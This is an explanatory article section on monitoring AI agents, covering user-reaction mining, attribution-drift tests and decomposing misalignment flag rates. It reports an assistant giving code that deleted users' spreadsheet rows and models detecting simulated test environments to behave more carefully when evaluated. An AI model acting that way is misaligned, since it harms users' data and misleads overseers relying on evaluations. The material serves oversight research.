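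Finding such behaviour requires evidence that the monitor doesn't use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether the assistant had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows. The problem showed only when the user ran the code and complained. A monitor that checked the exchange when the assistant replied would have had no record of the lost data.

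This method depends on users' reactions. When an agent works alone overnight, no user is there to react, so teams monitoring agents have to rely more on outside records and on reviewing random runs that the monitor didn't flag.

### Comparing attribution rankings

Companies that run machine-learning models can look for drift by comparing attributions from two periods. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* uses *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures how well an old ranking of inputs has held up. It sorts the inputs by their current attributions, then adds up their old attributions with less weight for lower positions. If aᵢ is the old attribution of the input now in position i, then

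DCG = a₁/log₂2 + a₂/log₂3 + a₃/log₂4 + …

Dividing this by the total for the old order gives nDCG, which is 1 if the order hasn't changed. AWS's software raises an alert when nDCG falls below 0.90, though AWS closed the service to new customers in July 2026.

In the three-fact example, the old shares of A, B and C were 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. With the renewed baseline, the order is B, C, A:

nDCG = (0.25/1 + 0.10/1.58 + 0.45/2) / (0.45/1 + 0.25/1.58 + 0.10/2) = 0.82

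This would set off an alert even though neither the run nor the monitor had changed. AWS applies the measure to attributions combined over many cases, but the same false alarm can occur there if the two periods have different baselines. Meta's system avoids it by using the same baseline for both periods. It also uses the same saved version of the model, so any change in the attributions must come from the data.

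nDCG uses the current attributions only for their order, so it can stay the same after a large change and drop after a small one. As the proportion of reference runs with credentials grows from zero to 28%, the share for credentials falls from 0.45 to 0.32, but nDCG stays at 1. At 30%, credentials and outgoing data swap places in the ranking and nDCG drops to 0.89, although both shares have barely changed since 28%.

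Vishnampet and colleagues avoid this by ranking inputs according to how much their importance has changed. They tried it on 11 faults, most of them simulated. Of the 22 corrupted inputs, 15 (68%) were among the 30 whose importance had changed most. A method that needs less computation, based on correlations between inputs and predictions, found 7 of 20 (35%) in the ten faults where they could apply it. Vishnampet's method tended to miss inputs that had mattered little before the fault. It also needs about 20 million runs of the model to compare two samples of 10,000 cases with 1,000 inputs each.

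### Training a classifier to tell old attributions from new

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It computes attributions for cases from both periods, labels them "old" and "new", and trains a classifier on some of the cases to tell the two apart. The classifier's AUC on the remaining cases measures the change, and an AUC of 0.5 means that it can't distinguish the periods. If it can, its weights show which inputs' attributions have changed.

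Tracking attributions over time can reveal changes that don't show up in any single input. Suppose 10% of runs handle credentials and 10% send data outside, independently, so 1% do both. Some months later, each rate is still 10%, but the same runs now do both. A test on either input alone finds no change, but ten times as many runs now get the 0.50 for the combination, and their attributions show it.

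Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, tested the method on artificial data of this kind, with two inputs that gradually became more correlated. A good measure of drift should rise along with the correlation:

| What the test compares | How closely it tracked the shift (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 |
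| Model's scores, by distance between distributions | 0.97 |
| Model's scores, with a classifier | 0.96 |
| Attribution rankings, with nDCG | 0.52 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 |

Attributions did far better than inputs but only slightly better than the model's scores, which need no extra computation. The result for the classifier on inputs may also be unfairly low. The classifier on attributions was a logistic regression, and if the one on inputs was too, it could not have detected a change in correlation alone. In another experiment, where the new data contained a group of people absent from the training data, testing the inputs one at a time tracked the size of the shift as well as the attributions did (0.99 against 0.98).

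The better reason to compare attributions is that they help explain a shift once someone has noticed it. Comparing them can also reveal a change that doesn't affect the scores, such as when one input's contribution rises by as much as another's falls. A change in an input that the monitor ignores usually won't cause a false alarm, unless the attributions use a conditional baseline.

The test can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to risk. If thieves start to disguise their transfers as routine backups, the same three facts indicate more risk, but the monitor's scores and attributions for them stay the same. Mougan Navarro notes that detecting such a change requires new cases with known answers. The experiments also used only tabular data, so it's unclear how well the test would work on transcripts.

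There is no standard AUC that should trigger an alarm. In one experiment on income data, half of the new cases came from a group absent from the training data, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the choice of model and classifier. A monitoring team could set its own threshold by first comparing periods in which nothing important changed. Even then, an alarm might go off only because the deployment has a new customer.

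### Explaining a change in the flag rate

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags from step to step during reinforcement learning, and a rise could come from a change in the model, its tasks or the monitor. The company says that changes in users, tasks and settings make models hard to compare. One of its remedies is to have different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls. This lets the new agent take actions that the original agent didn't.

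With such a set, a team can change one thing at a time. Here are invented flag rates for an update that changed everything at once:

| Model | Tasks | Monitor | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 1.0% |
| New | Old | Old | 1.2% |
| New | New | Old | 1.7% |
| New | New | New | 2.1% |

In this order, the model accounts for 0.2 of the 1.1 percentage points, the tasks for 0.5 and the monitor for 0.4. A different order could give different amounts, for example if the new model misbehaves only on the new tasks. Averaging over all six orders, as a Shapley value does, would require measuring the other four combinations.

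The simulation can also distort the result. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses may let a model detect that its environment is artificial, and that models are getting better at this. A newer model might then behave more carefully than it would in real use, and the table would wrongly show an improvement. The fixed conversations also become less representative as people find new uses for their agents. A team has to keep adding recent conversations and score the old ones separately, so that it can still compare each new model with the last.
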